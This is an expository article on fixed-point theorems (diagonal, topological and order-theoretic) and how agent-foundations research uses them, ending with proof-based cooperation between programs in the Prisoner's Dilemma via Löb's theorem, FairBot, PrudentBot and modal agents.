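# Fixed-point theorems in agent foundations

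## Three ways to guarantee that x = f(x) has a solution

A fixed point of a function f is a value x with x = f(x) or, if f returns a set of values, a value x that belongs to f(x). A fixed-point theorem guarantees that every function that meets certain conditions has a fixed point. Agent foundations is the part of AI alignment research that studies idealised agents using logic, probability and game theory. The Moonshot Alignment Program's *Theoretical Agent Foundations*, a guide for trainees, says the field aims to find precise definitions of agency, preference and learning that still work under realistic limits on computation. The agents it studies usually reason about a world that contains themselves, their successors, or other agents who are reasoning about them.

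Suppose an agent forecasts its own next action and the forecast influences that action. Let x be the forecast and f(x) the action the agent takes when it holds that forecast. The forecast is correct exactly when x = f(x). If two agents forecast each other, one acting by f and the other by g, correct forecasts must satisfy both x = f(y) and y = g(x), which is a fixed-point equation for the pair (x, y). If the function has no fixed point, no forecast can be correct, however much computing power is available.

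Functions without fixed points are easy to find. Suppose an agent's action is either 0 or 1, and f(x) is the action it takes when the forecast is x. If the agent does the opposite of the forecast, then f(x) = 1 − x, and neither 0 nor 1 solves x = 1 − x. If it copies the forecast, then f(x) = x, and both values are solutions, so the equation doesn't determine which action it takes. These are the two simplest problems a self-referring agent can run into. They make good test cases because every fixed-point theorem has to rule out the first, either by allowing fewer functions or by allowing more values of x.

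In 2018 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sorted the theorems into three groups, each with a central example: diagonal (Lawvere's theorem), topological (Brouwer's) and iterative (Banach's). The iterative group divides into theorems about ordered sets, such as Tarski's, and theorems about distances, such as Banach's. The theorems about ordered sets suit programs especially well, because a program that has not yet produced any output fits naturally at the bottom of an order.

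### Diagonal theorems

A diagonal theorem produces its fixed point by applying a coded object to its own code. Lawvere's *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* (2006, reprinted from 1969) derives the well-known arguments of Cantor, Russell, Gödel and Tarski from one such theorem in category theory. Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* restates the theorem for sets and functions, where it requires only a table.

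Let the elements of a set A label both the rows and the columns of a table, and let the entries come from a set B. Write E(a, x) for the entry in row a and column x. We can think of A as a set of program codes and E(a, x) as the output of program a on input x. Suppose every function h from A to B occurs as a row, meaning that for each h there is an a such that E(a, x) = h(x) for all x. Then every function g from B to B has a fixed point.

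The proof goes as follows. Define h(x) = g(E(x, x)), which amounts to walking down the diagonal of the table and applying g to each entry. By hypothesis h is one of the rows, say row a. So E(a, x) = h(x) for every x, and in particular for x = a. Hence

E(a, a) = h(a) = g(E(a, a)),

and E(a, a) is a fixed point of g.

Mathematicians first met the argument in its negative form, which says that if some g has no fixed point, then no such table exists. For example, if B = {0, 1} and g swaps 0 and 1, the result is Cantor's theorem that no list indexed by a set A can contain all the subsets of A. Ordinary sets almost never satisfy the hypothesis. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (Higuchi, 2025) proves that if the rows include all functions from A to B, then B has exactly one element, because any larger set has a function that moves every element. To get a useful fixed point, one must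 restrict the functions (to the computable ones, say, or those that a formula defines) and then show that the table lists all of them. The second step is the hard part in every application. The proof doesn't need the full hypothesis, though, because it uses only the row for g applied to the diagonal.

Coming arbitrarily close to every function from A to B is not enough for Lawvere's theorem. nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* gives a counterexample in which A is the set of natural numbers and B is a circle. Some countable list of sequences of points on the circle comes arbitrarily close to every such sequence, but a nontrivial rotation of the circle has no fixed point.

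No computable table that is defined everywhere can list every computable function from numbers to {0, 1} that always halts. If F were such a table, 1 − F(n, n) would also be such a function, so it would be some row m of F. Then F(m, m) would equal 1 − F(m, m), which is impossible. Computability theory avoids this contradiction by including programs that may never halt. These programs have a universal interpreter and a fixed-point theorem, Kleene's second recursion theorem. Kleene proved it in 1938 in the last two lines of a section of a short note (Moschovakis, *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*).

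Let φ_e be the function that program number e computes, possibly undefined on some inputs. The recursion theorem, in a form that logicians often credit to Hartley Rogers, states that for every computable f that always halts, there is an e with φ_e = φ_{f(e)}. In other words, any mechanical way of rewriting programs leaves the behavior of some program unchanged. To prove this, let q(x) be the code of a program that, on input z, runs program x on its own code x and, if that halts with some output v, runs program v on z. Computing q(x) always halts, even if the program it produces does not. Now let b be a code for the function that sends x to f(q(x)), and let e = q(b). Program e first runs b on b, which returns f(q(b)) = f(e), and then runs program f(e) on the original input. So e and f(e) compute the same function.

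Here a fixed point is a program e that computes the same function as program f(e), though their texts may well differ. For example, if f(n) = n + 1, no number satisfies n = n + 1, but for some e, programs e and e + 1 compute the same function.

Agents need the theorem in a slightly different form, which the course text *The Recursion Theorem* takes as its main statement: for every program p with two inputs there is a program q such that q, on input r, does whatever p does on the pair (q, r). To get this from the version above, let f(e) be the code of the program that takes r and runs p on (e, r). A programmer may therefore write "let me be my own source code" at the top of any program, and some program will carry that out without opening its own file. The smallest case is a quine, a program whose output is its own text. In Python:

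```python
s='s=%r\nprint(s%%s)'
print(s%s)
```

The string s is a template for the whole program. The expression s%s replaces %r with a quoted copy of s and turns the double percent sign into a single one, which reproduces both lines of the program exactly. The template is used as both instructions and data, just as a indexed both the row and the column. The program can also do other things with its text besides print it. If the print command in both lines uses len(s%s) instead of s%s, the program outputs its own length. If it uses a proof search instead, the program can look for theorems about what it will do.

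In logic the same trick gives the diagonal lemma. Write ⌜θ⌝ for the number that codes a formula θ. The setting is Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers, or any theory that extends it. For every formula α(y) with one free variable there is a sentence G such that the theory proves

G ↔ α(⌜G⌝).

To construct G, let d be the function that takes the code n of a one-variable formula and returns the code of that formula with the numeral n in place of the variable. PA has a formula for d because d is computable. Let β(v) be the formula α(d(v)), let e be the code of β, and let G be β(e). By the definition of d, d(e) is the code of G, so G, which is α(d(e)), is provably equivalent to α(⌜G⌝). When α(y) means "y has no proof", G is Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to its own unprovability. When α(y) means "y is not true", the construction gives Tarski's theorem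 that a consistent theory of this kind has no truth predicate for its own language. The proof of Löb's theorem, on which proof-based cooperation between programs rests, starts from a sentence constructed the same way.

Lawvere's theorem is better understood as a pattern that each application has to prove again in its own terms. Yanofsky presents the diagonal lemma as a direct application, in which the values are sentences, provably equivalent sentences count as one, and g sends a sentence P to α(⌜P⌝). Higuchi points out that two equivalent sentences have different codes, and α may hold for one code and not the other, so g is not a well-defined function once equivalent sentences count as the same. The lemma still holds, but Higuchi proves it by running the argument on codes throughout, as above, and proves the recursion theorem separately.

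Diagonal theorems have the practical advantage of producing an explicit fixed point, a program or sentence that one could write down, but they don't guarantee that it is useful. For example, let f turn each program e into one that runs e and outputs 1 minus the result. By the recursion theorem, some e satisfies φ_e = 1 − φ_e. Since no integer equals 1 minus itself, that program never halts on any input.

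### Topological theorems

Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point for every continuous function f from a nonempty compact convex set in n-dimensional space to itself. (Compact here means closed and bounded, and convex means that the set contains the whole segment between any two of its points.) This is easy to see in one dimension. If f maps [0, 1] into itself, then f(x) − x is at least 0 at x = 0 and at most 0 at x = 1, so by continuity it equals 0 somewhere in [0, 1].

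None of the hypotheses can be dropped. The function x + 1 has no fixed point on the whole line, because the line is unbounded. The function x/2 has none on the interval from 0 to 1 with 0 left out, because that interval is not closed. A quarter turn of a circle has none, because a circle is not convex. A discontinuous function can jump from above the line y = x to below it without meeting it.

Discontinuities are a problem for agents because a decision maker who picks the better of two options switches abruptly when their values cross. Let x be the forecast probability that an agent takes action 1, and suppose the agent always takes action 1 when x is below 1/2 and action 0 when x is above 1/2. Whichever action it takes at x = 1/2, no forecast matches the actual probability of action 1, so there is no fixed point.

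*A Generalization of Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem* (Kakutani, 1941) extends Brouwer's theorem to functions that return sets. Let K be a non-empty compact convex set in n-dimensional space, and let F assign to every x in K a non-empty, closed, convex subset F(x) of K. Suppose also that F has a closed graph, meaning that if xₙ tends to x, yₙ tends to y, and each yₙ belongs to F(xₙ), then y belongs to F(x). Then some x in K belongs to F(x).

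The contrary agent shows why the conditions are needed. If the agent may randomise in any proportion at a tie, F(1/2) is the whole interval [0, 1], all the hypotheses hold, and 1/2 is a fixed point. If the agent could take either action at a tie but could not mix them, F(1/2) would be the two-point set {0, 1}, which is not convex, and there would be no fixed point. If F(1/2) were only {0}, the graph would not be closed, because forecasts just below 1/2 all lead to action 1 but 1 is not in F(1/2), and again there would be no fixed point.

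Kakutani's proof is less than two pages long. We cut a simplex (such as a triangle or tetrahedron) into small simplexes, choose any point of F(x) at each corner x of the subdivision, and interpolate linearly within each small simplex to get a continuous function. By Brouwer's theorem, this function has a fixed point xₙ, which is a weighted average of the chosen values at the corners of one small simplex. We repeat this with finer and finer subdivisions and pick a subsequence along which the points xₙ, the weights and the corner values all converge. Because F has a closed graph, every limiting corner value lies in F(x), where x is the limit of the xₙ. Because F(x) is convex, it also contains their weighted average, which is x.

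The proof gives no method for finding x. Each stage appeals to Brouwer's theorem, and the proof then uses a subsequence that exists by compactness, with no rule for choosing it. A search will eventually find points that f moves by less than any given amount, but such a point may be far from every fixed point, and some computable functions on a square have no computable fixed point. Nor can any general method choose a fixed point that varies continuously with f. For example, shifting "copy" on [0, 1] by a small amount t gives f(x) = x + t, cut off at 0 and 1. The only fixed point is 1 when t is positive and 0 when t is negative, so even a tiny measurement error that changes the sign of t moves the answer from one end of the interval to the other.

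The theorems of Brouwer and Kakutani do not guarantee a unique solution, because their hypotheses allow the identity function, for which every point is a solution. Uniqueness requires an additional condition. Their conditions are mild so that they cover cases with several solutions. Game theory is the standard example. John Nash used both theorems in 1950 and 1951 to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium, and many games have several.

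Agent foundations mostly needs these theorems in infinitely many dimensions. An agent that assigns a probability to every sentence of arithmetic has an infinite list of probabilities, and a fixed point has to determine all of them at once. Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, and Ky Fan, in the same year, extended Kakutani's theorem to locally convex Hausdorff topological vector spaces. These are, roughly, spaces with addition, scaling and limits in which distinct points have disjoint neighbourhoods and every point has arbitrarily small convex neighbourhoods. If K is a non-empty compact convex subset of such a space, and F maps each point of K to a non-empty convex subset of K and has a closed graph, then F has a fixed point. The space of all infinite lists of real numbers qualifies, with convergence taken entry by entry, and the lists whose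 entries all lie in [0, 1] form a compact convex subset.

Glicksberg reduced the infinite-dimensional problem to Kakutani's theorem. Given a small neighbourhood V of zero, compactness guarantees finitely many points of K such that every point of K is within V of at least one of them. The convex hull of these points is finite-dimensional. If we enlarge the values of F by V and restrict the resulting map to this hull, Kakutani's theorem gives a point that is fixed up to an error in V. As V shrinks, these approximate fixed points have an accumulation point in K, which is an exact fixed point because F has a closed graph. The proof again uses compactness to show that a point exists without constructing it, so the infinite-dimensional theorem, like the finite-dimensional one, doesn't provide a method for finding a fixed point.

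### Order-theoretic theorems

Order-theoretic fixed-point theorems require f to preserve an order, meaning that if x ≤ y then f(x) ≤ f(y), but they don't require continuity or a notion of distance. The basic result is the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications* (Tarski, 1955) proves in its general form. It applies to a complete lattice, an ordered set in which every subset has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Every order-preserving function from a complete lattice to itself has a fixed point, and the fixed points themselves form a complete lattice, so there is a least one and a greatest one.

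The least fixed point is p, the greatest lower bound of the set P of all x with f(x) ≤ x. For any x in P we have p ≤ x, hence f(p) ≤ f(x) ≤ x. So f(p) is also a lower bound of P, and f(p) ≤ p. Applying f to both sides gives f(f(p)) ≤ f(p), so f(p) belongs to P, and therefore p ≤ f(p). The two inequalities give f(p) = p. Every other fixed point belongs to P and so lies above p.

It follows that a function from [0, 1] to itself that never decreases has a fixed point, no matter how many jumps it has. Brouwer's theorem does not cover functions with jumps. The lattice must be complete, because Davis (1955) proved in *A Characterization of Complete Lattices* that if every increasing function on a lattice has a fixed point, the lattice is complete.

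If f is monotone, applying it repeatedly to the bottom element ⊥ gives a sequence ⊥ ≤ f(⊥) ≤ f(f(⊥)) ≤ … that climbs toward the least fixed point but may not reach it, even in the limit. For example, add two elements to the natural numbers, ∞ above all of them and ∞ + 1 above ∞, and let f add 1 to every element except ∞ + 1, which it maps to itself. The iterates 0, 1, 2, … have ∞ as their least upper bound, but f(∞) = ∞ + 1, which is the only fixed point. *Constructive Versions of Tarski's Fixed Point Theorems* (Cousot and Cousot, 1979) proves Tarski's theorem by continuing the iteration past such limits, for as many further steps as the lattice requires.

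Kleene's least-fixed-point theorem gives the condition under which iterating f over the natural numbers is enough to obtain a least fixed point. It requires less of the order than Tarski's theorem does, but more of f. The order must have a bottom element ⊥ and a least upper bound for every increasing sequence (the usual statement has "directed sets", of which increasing sequences are the typical case). The function f must be continuous, meaning that it maps the least upper bound of an increasing sequence to the least upper bound of the images. Then the least upper bound of ⊥, f(⊥), f(f(⊥)), … is the least fixed point of f. It is fixed because applying f shifts the sequence by one place, which leaves the least upper bound unchanged. It is least because any fixed point x lies above ⊥, hence above f(⊥), and so on up the sequence.

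This theorem fits programs well if ⊥ stands for "no output yet". Higuchi works through the factorial function, with the recursive rule that 0! is 1 and (n + 1)! is (n + 1) times n!. The rule defines an operation Φ that turns one partly defined function into another. Applying Φ once to the function that is ⊥ everywhere gives a function that is correct at 0 and ⊥ elsewhere. After k applications, the function is correct for all n below k. The limit is the factorial function, and the number of applications needed to reach n! is the number of nested calls a computer would make to compute it. The least fixed point is thus the function computed by running the recursive definition, with ⊥ wherever the run never produces a value.

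Two different theorems carry Kleene's name, and the literature on agents uses both. The recursion theorem takes a transformation of program texts and returns a text, while the least-fixed-point theorem takes a transformation of behaviour and returns a behaviour. Only the recursion theorem covers programs that do something with source code other than run it, such as a program that prints its own length or searches for proofs about its own text. The results of such programs depend on how the code is written, so they can differ even between two pieces of code with the same behaviour. However, the least-fixed-point theorem identifies the solution exactly, whereas the recursion theorem guarantees only that some solution exists and provides one example.

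Order-theoretic reasoning is also used with functions that do not preserve order, where Tarski's theorem does not apply. In *Fixed Points in Epistemic Game Theory*, Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler studied which strategies players can choose if each is rational, believes the other is rational, believes the other believes this, and so on. They described the possible sets of strategies as the fixed points of a map on a lattice. Because this map does not preserve order, they showed that fixed points exist in another way. In a finite game, one can delete dominated strategies in rounds until there are none left to delete, and the remaining strategies form a fixed point.

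None of this guarantees a unique fixed point in general, but Banach's theorem does, under a condition on distances. Let f map a nonempty complete metric space to itself, where complete means that every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. Suppose there is a constant c < 1 such that the distance between f(x) and f(y) is always at most c times the distance between x and y. Then f has exactly one fixed point, and iteration from any starting point converges to it. The fixed point is unique because if p and q are both fixed, the distance between f(p) and f(q) equals the distance between p and q but is also at most c times that distance, so it must be zero. After n steps of iteration, the distance to the fixed point is at most cⁿ/(1 − c) times the length of the first step. Few problems about agents meet the condition, since it requires that a change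 in what agents expect of one another always produce a smaller change in how they act.

### The two test equations in three sets of values

| Equation | {0, 1} | [0, 1] | {⊥, 0, 1} |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do the opposite", x = 1 − x | no solution | 1/2 | ⊥ |
| "Copy", x = x | 0 and 1 | every number in the interval | ⊥, 0 and 1; the least is ⊥ |

When x ranges over the interval [0, 1], it represents the probability of action 1. The function f(x) = 1 − x is continuous, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees a solution, and solving x = 1 − x gives 1/2 as the only one. The forecaster then predicts only the odds of each action, not which one the agent will take, and the agent must choose at random. Iterating f from 0 doesn't reach this solution, since it gives 1, then 0, then 1 again. Banach's theorem narrowly fails to apply because f preserves distances instead of shrinking them. A slightly less contrary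 agent, with f(x) = 1/2 − 0.8(x − 1/2), has the same fixed point, but iterating from 0 now gives 0.9, 0.18, 0.756 and so on, each a fifth closer to 1/2 than the last.

The set {⊥, 0, 1} has ⊥ below both 0 and 1, which are not comparable to each other. It meets the conditions of Kleene's least-fixed-point theorem, even though it is not a complete lattice, since 0 and 1 have no common upper bound. "Do the opposite" becomes the function that swaps 0 and 1 and leaves ⊥ unchanged, because a program that waits for a forecast before contradicting it produces nothing if the forecast never comes. This function preserves the order, and its only fixed point is ⊥, so the equation's only solution is a computation that never ends.

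Adding a third value does not guarantee a solution unless the function treats ⊥ as missing information. In Yanofsky's version of the strengthened liar paradox, the values are true, false and meaningless, and the function sends true to false and the other two to true, so it has no fixed point. If "meaningless" is placed at the bottom, the function does not preserve the order, because going up from meaningless to true changes the output from true to false, which is not a step up. The corresponding agent would act on the fact that a forecast will never arrive. No program can do that in general, because it would have to solve the halting problem, so the least-fixed-point theorem can safely be applied to agents that are programs and run one another.

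"Copy" is the more awkward of the two because all three sets contain solutions and the theorems differ in which one, if any, they pick out. Brouwer's theorem does not single out any number in [0, 1]. The Knaster–Tarski theorem, applied to the same interval with its usual order, gives 0 as the least solution and 1 as the greatest, but this depends only on how someone chose to number the actions. In {⊥, 0, 1} the iteration starts at ⊥ and stays there. Two programs that each run the other in order to copy it will wait forever, although both returning 0 and both returning 1 would be solutions. The program constructed in the proof of the recursion theorem also runs forever when f is the identity, because it computes its own code and then runs it.

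### Which results use which theorem

Garrabrant's 2018 survey also listed which fixed-point theorems MIRI's own results use. Kakutani's theorem is used for reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that may consult the same oracle, and for probabilistic truth predicates, which assign probabilities to sentences about those same probabilities. He listed Brouwer's theorem for logical inductors, which put prices on sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted, so that no efficient trader can exploit them without bound. His entries for the diagonal theorems were cooperation between programs that find proofs about each other, the obstacle that Löb's theorem poses to an agent trusting its own reasoning, and quines, without which it would be unclear how an agent could reason about itself.

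His examples for the iterative theorems came from outside the field: the long-run distribution of a Markov chain, the quick computation of correlated equilibria in games, and the convergence of gradient descent on well-behaved functions. He also thought that results built on the topological theorems inherit most of those theorems' defects, as with Nash equilibria, which exist but are rarely unique, are hard to compute and can look arbitrary.

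## Making two programs cooperate by proving things about each other

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns a player one more point than cooperating, whatever the other player does. If they play only once, two players who each maximise their own score will therefore both defect and get 1 point each, although they would each have got 2 if both had cooperated.

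Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should be able to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano et al., 2014) recounts his reasoning that two rational players in the same situation will make the same choice, so each is choosing between 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Human players can't check that the other will reason as they do, but programs can if each reads the other's source code before it moves.

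### Programs that cooperate only with exact copies

Suppose each player submits a program, the two programs read each other and output C (cooperate) or D (defect), and the players get the resulting points. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, where neither player could get more points by submitting a different program. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) credit the concept to Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium, because a player who switches programs faces a defector and can't do better than defect.

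The game also has a cooperative equilibrium. Let CliqueBot be the program that cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. CliqueBot has to refer to its own source code, and the recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If one player switches to any other program, CliqueBot defects against it, and that player gets at most 1. CliqueBot is also *unexploitable*, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

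Two copies of CliqueBot will defect against each other if one has an extra space in its source code. R. Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988) invented CliqueBot independently. According to *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula in the language of recursion theory, so the two would have defected against each other. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but two different programs would then cooperate only if each programmer had anticipated the other's program. A program could instead run its opponent to see what it does, but this leads to an infinite regress when the opponent does the same, unless the programs take precautions described in a later section.

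### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot cooperates with an opponent X if and only if Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Write X(Y) for the sentence "X cooperates with Y", and □A for the arithmetical sentence saying that A has a proof in PA. Then FairBot satisfies

FairBot(X) ↔ □X(FairBot)

for every X. FairBot's definition mentions FairBot, which the diagonal lemma allows. Taken literally, the program would search for ever when there is no proof to find, so LaVictoire and colleagues let their agents consult an oracle that knows which statements have proofs. DupocBot(k), the version whose search stops at proof length k, needs more delicate arguments.

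When FairBot plays itself, its action p satisfies p ↔ □p. Only mutual cooperation is possible, by a theorem that Martin Löb proved to answer a question from Leon Henkin, who had asked in 1952 what follows about a sentence that asserts its own provability. At first sight mutual defection also looks consistent, because p ↔ □p resembles the "copy" equation x = x, and a proof that FairBot cooperates with itself seems to need an earlier proof of the same thing.

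Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A. The proof needs only the diagonal lemma and three facts about provability, now known as the derivability conditions:

- D1: if PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
- D2: PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- D3: PA proves □A → □□A.

D1 holds because PA can check any particular proof. D2 holds because joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A gives a proof of B. D3 is D1 carried out inside PA. The derivation below follows the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, with every step written out. Assume that PA proves □A → A. Then PA proves each of these lines:

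1. B ↔ (□B → A), for some sentence B, by the diagonal lemma. *This is where the fixed point enters.*
2. □(B → (□B → A)), from the left-to-right half of line 1 by D1.
3. □B → □(□B → A), from line 2 by D2.
4. □B → (□□B → □A), from line 3 by D2.
5. □B → □□B, by D3.
6. □B → □A, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □B → A, from line 6 and the assumption □A → A.
8. B, from line 7 and the right-to-left half of line 1.
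9. □B, from line 8 by D1.
10. A, from lines 7 and 9.

The sentence B is defined to be equivalent to "if B is provable, then A". The proof uses both directions of this equivalence. Line 2 derives the conditional from B, and line 8 derives B from the conditional once PA has proved it.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, stresses that the hypothesis of Löb's theorem concerns what PA can prove about its own proofs, not what we believe about PA from outside. The theorem doesn't justify believing A whenever A would be true if provable, though it is easy to misread that way. We may be confident that everything PA proves is true, but PA proves □A → A only for those A that it proves. When A is the contradiction 0 = 1, this is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 expresses the consistency of PA, so if PA proved it, PA would also prove 0 = 1. The same limit makes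 it hard for an agent to trust a successor that reasons as it does.

A single application of Löb's theorem shows that FairBot cooperates with itself. PA proves □FairBot(FairBot) → FairBot(FairBot) from FairBot's definition, so by Löb's theorem it also proves FairBot(FairBot). FairBot finds this proof and cooperates. Vladimir Slepnev first showed this in an unpublished draft.

Barasz and colleagues also give a version that works when the two programs are written differently. Let a be "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and b be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". PA proves □b → a and □a → b. If PA has a proof of "a and b", it has a proof of each, so PA proves □(a and b) → (a and b). Löb's theorem then gives "a and b". The two programs can even use different formal systems, as long as both systems prove everything PA proves and PA can verify this.

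Löb's theorem selects whichever action the program takes on finding a proof, which need not be cooperation. FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself because it cooperates on finding a proof and defects by default. A program that instead defects exactly when PA proves that its opponent defects, and cooperates otherwise, will defect against a copy of itself, because its action satisfies the same equation with "defect" in place of "cooperate".

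FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, meaning that everything PA proves is true. It cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with it, so X does cooperate. Without soundness, FairBot can be exploited. Suppose a FairBot searches for proofs in PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", and its opponent cooperates if and only if PA is inconsistent. This FairBot proves that the opponent cooperates, so it cooperates too, but the opponent defects because PA is consistent.

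Two FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) divides the argument into feasibility (the step from Löb's theorem to mutual cooperation) and stability (neither player gains by switching programs). A player who switches gets at most 2 points, the same as before, if the new program cooperates with FairBot, and only 1 if it defects, because FairBot then defects too.

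### Modal agents and the uniqueness of their fixed points

FairBot's behaviour depends only on what PA can prove about its opponent's actions. Barasz and colleagues turn this into a general class, the *modal agents*. A modal agent X has a formula φ and a fixed list of simpler modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ such that for every opponent Z, PA proves

X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)),

where φ uses only "and", "or", "not", "if" and □, and every statement about Z's actions sits under a box. An agent whose formula mentions no simpler agents has rank 0. FairBot has rank 0, with φ(p) = □p. So do CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects.

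When two modal agents meet, we can substitute one formula into the other and get a single equation p ↔ ψ(p) for the action of one of them. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975 that every such equation has a solution in GL, the logic of provability named after Gödel and Löb, if each p in ψ(p) is within the scope of a box. GL extends ordinary propositional logic with the box, the axioms D2 and □(□A → A) → □A, and a rule matching D1. The solution is a formula that does not contain p, and all solutions are provably equivalent.

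Uniqueness also follows from Löb's theorem. Suppose PA proves both p ↔ ψ(p) and q ↔ ψ(q). If PA also proved p ↔ q, replacing p by q inside a box would make no difference, so ψ(p) and ψ(q) would have the same truth value, and so would p and q. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □(p ↔ q) → (p ↔ q). By Löb's theorem, it then proves p ↔ q.

With the box, the two test equations, "copy" and "do the opposite", each have exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence. The solution of the first, p ↔ □p, is any theorem, such as 1 = 1. The solution of the second, p ↔ ¬□p, is Gödel's sentence, which is equivalent to ¬□(0 = 1), the statement that PA is consistent. It is true, but PA cannot prove it. An agent acting on the second equation therefore has a definite action, but PA can't prove which one.

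The box matters for programs too. Barasz and colleagues mention an earlier proposal by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge in which strategies respond to each other's outputs rather than to proofs about those outputs. Many of the resulting equations have several fixed points or none, so the proposal doesn't give an algorithm for playing the game.

Because PA proves that the solution is unique, the outcome of a match between modal agents depends only on their formulas, not on other features of their code. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, since it cooperates with itself but defects against a rewritten copy that behaves identically.

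### Computing the outcome of a match

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, because PA easily proves that CooperateBot cooperates. Against this opponent it could have had 3 points instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to take the extra point while still cooperating with FairBot. PrudentBot cooperates with X if and only if

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

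PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. In general, PA+(n+1) is PA+n with the axiom that PA+n is consistent.

One can work out the actions of PrudentBot and the other modal agents by hand by assigning every formula a truth value at each of the levels 0, 1, 2, …. The formula □A is true at level n exactly when A is true at every level below n. No level is below 0, so every boxed formula is true there, even □(0 = 1). Level 0 represents a hypothetical situation in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything, level 1 represents one in which PA is consistent but proves that it isn't, and so on. This is the standard possible-worlds semantics for GL restricted to a single chain of worlds, which is enough for formulas without free variables.

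PA proves a formula without free variables exactly when the formula is true at every level, and PA+n proves it exactly when it is true at every level from n upward. The truth value of each such formula stops changing at some level, and its final value is the formula's actual truth value.

The method also helps explain the fixed-point theorem. If every p in ψ(p) is under a box, the value of ψ(p) at level n depends only on the values of p at lower levels. So the equation p ↔ ψ(p) uniquely determines p at level 0, then at level 1, and so on. Unlike the functions in Kleene's least-fixed-point theorem, ψ need not preserve an order, so it can contain negations anywhere.

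When FairBot plays against itself, p ↔ □p, where p is the statement that FairBot cooperates. At level 0, □p is true, so FairBot cooperates. At each higher level, □p is true because FairBot cooperates at all lower levels, so it cooperates there too. Since FairBot cooperates at every level, PA proves that it cooperates.

Against DefectBot, FairBot's formula is □(0 = 1), since DefectBot never cooperates. The formula is true at level 0 and false at every higher level, so FairBot defects. PA+1 can prove that FairBot defects, but PA can't, because PA can't rule out that it is inconsistent and that FairBot finds a bogus proof that DefectBot cooperates.

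PrudentBot needs one more rule, which is that the claim "PA+1 proves A" is true at level n when A is true at every level from 1 to n − 1. The claim is therefore automatically true at levels 0 and 1.

- *Against FairBot.* FairBot defects against DefectBot from level 1 upward, so PrudentBot's second condition holds at every level. What remains is that each program cooperates if PA proves that the other does, as with two FairBots. Both cooperate at every level.
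- *Against CooperateBot.* The first condition always holds. The second would require CooperateBot to defect against DefectBot, which it never does, so the condition holds only at levels 0 and 1, where there is nothing to check. From level 2 upward PrudentBot defects.
- *Against DefectBot.* The second condition always holds. The first holds only at level 0, so PrudentBot defects from level 1 upward.
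- *Against itself.* The previous case shows that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot from level 1 upward, so the second condition holds at every level. PrudentBot cooperates at every level.

The table lists what the first-named program does at each level.

| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and up | Weakest system that proves the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against itself | C | C | C | PA |
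| FairBot against CooperateBot | C | C | C | PA |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | PA+1 |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | PA |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | PA+2 |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | PA+1 |
| PrudentBot against itself | C | C | C | PA |

*Robust Cooperation* checks its results with a computer program, written by two of its coauthors, that works out such matches. A general procedure exists because GL is decidable, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that deciding it is PSPACE-complete, so long formulas may take impractically long. Arbital's *Modal combat* points out that this limits what the formulas can express, since they cannot contain quantifiers. No modal agent can have the rule "cooperate with X if X is unexploitable", because that is a claim about every possible opponent of X.

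### Why defect against a program that always cooperates?

Barasz and colleagues argue against regarding FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot as a virtue, because it is too tempting to think of CooperateBot as a person. Their example is someone with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect their friends. The virus could mutate into something that would put its host in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a full outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, and nobody feels obliged to spread the virus in return. They argue that a great many things in the world could count as a CooperateBot under some description.

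The example works because viruses have no interests that most of us care about. The paper acknowledges that if they did, the payoffs would be different and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. So the objection to FairBot is only that it does not maximise its own score, which is a player's goal in the game.

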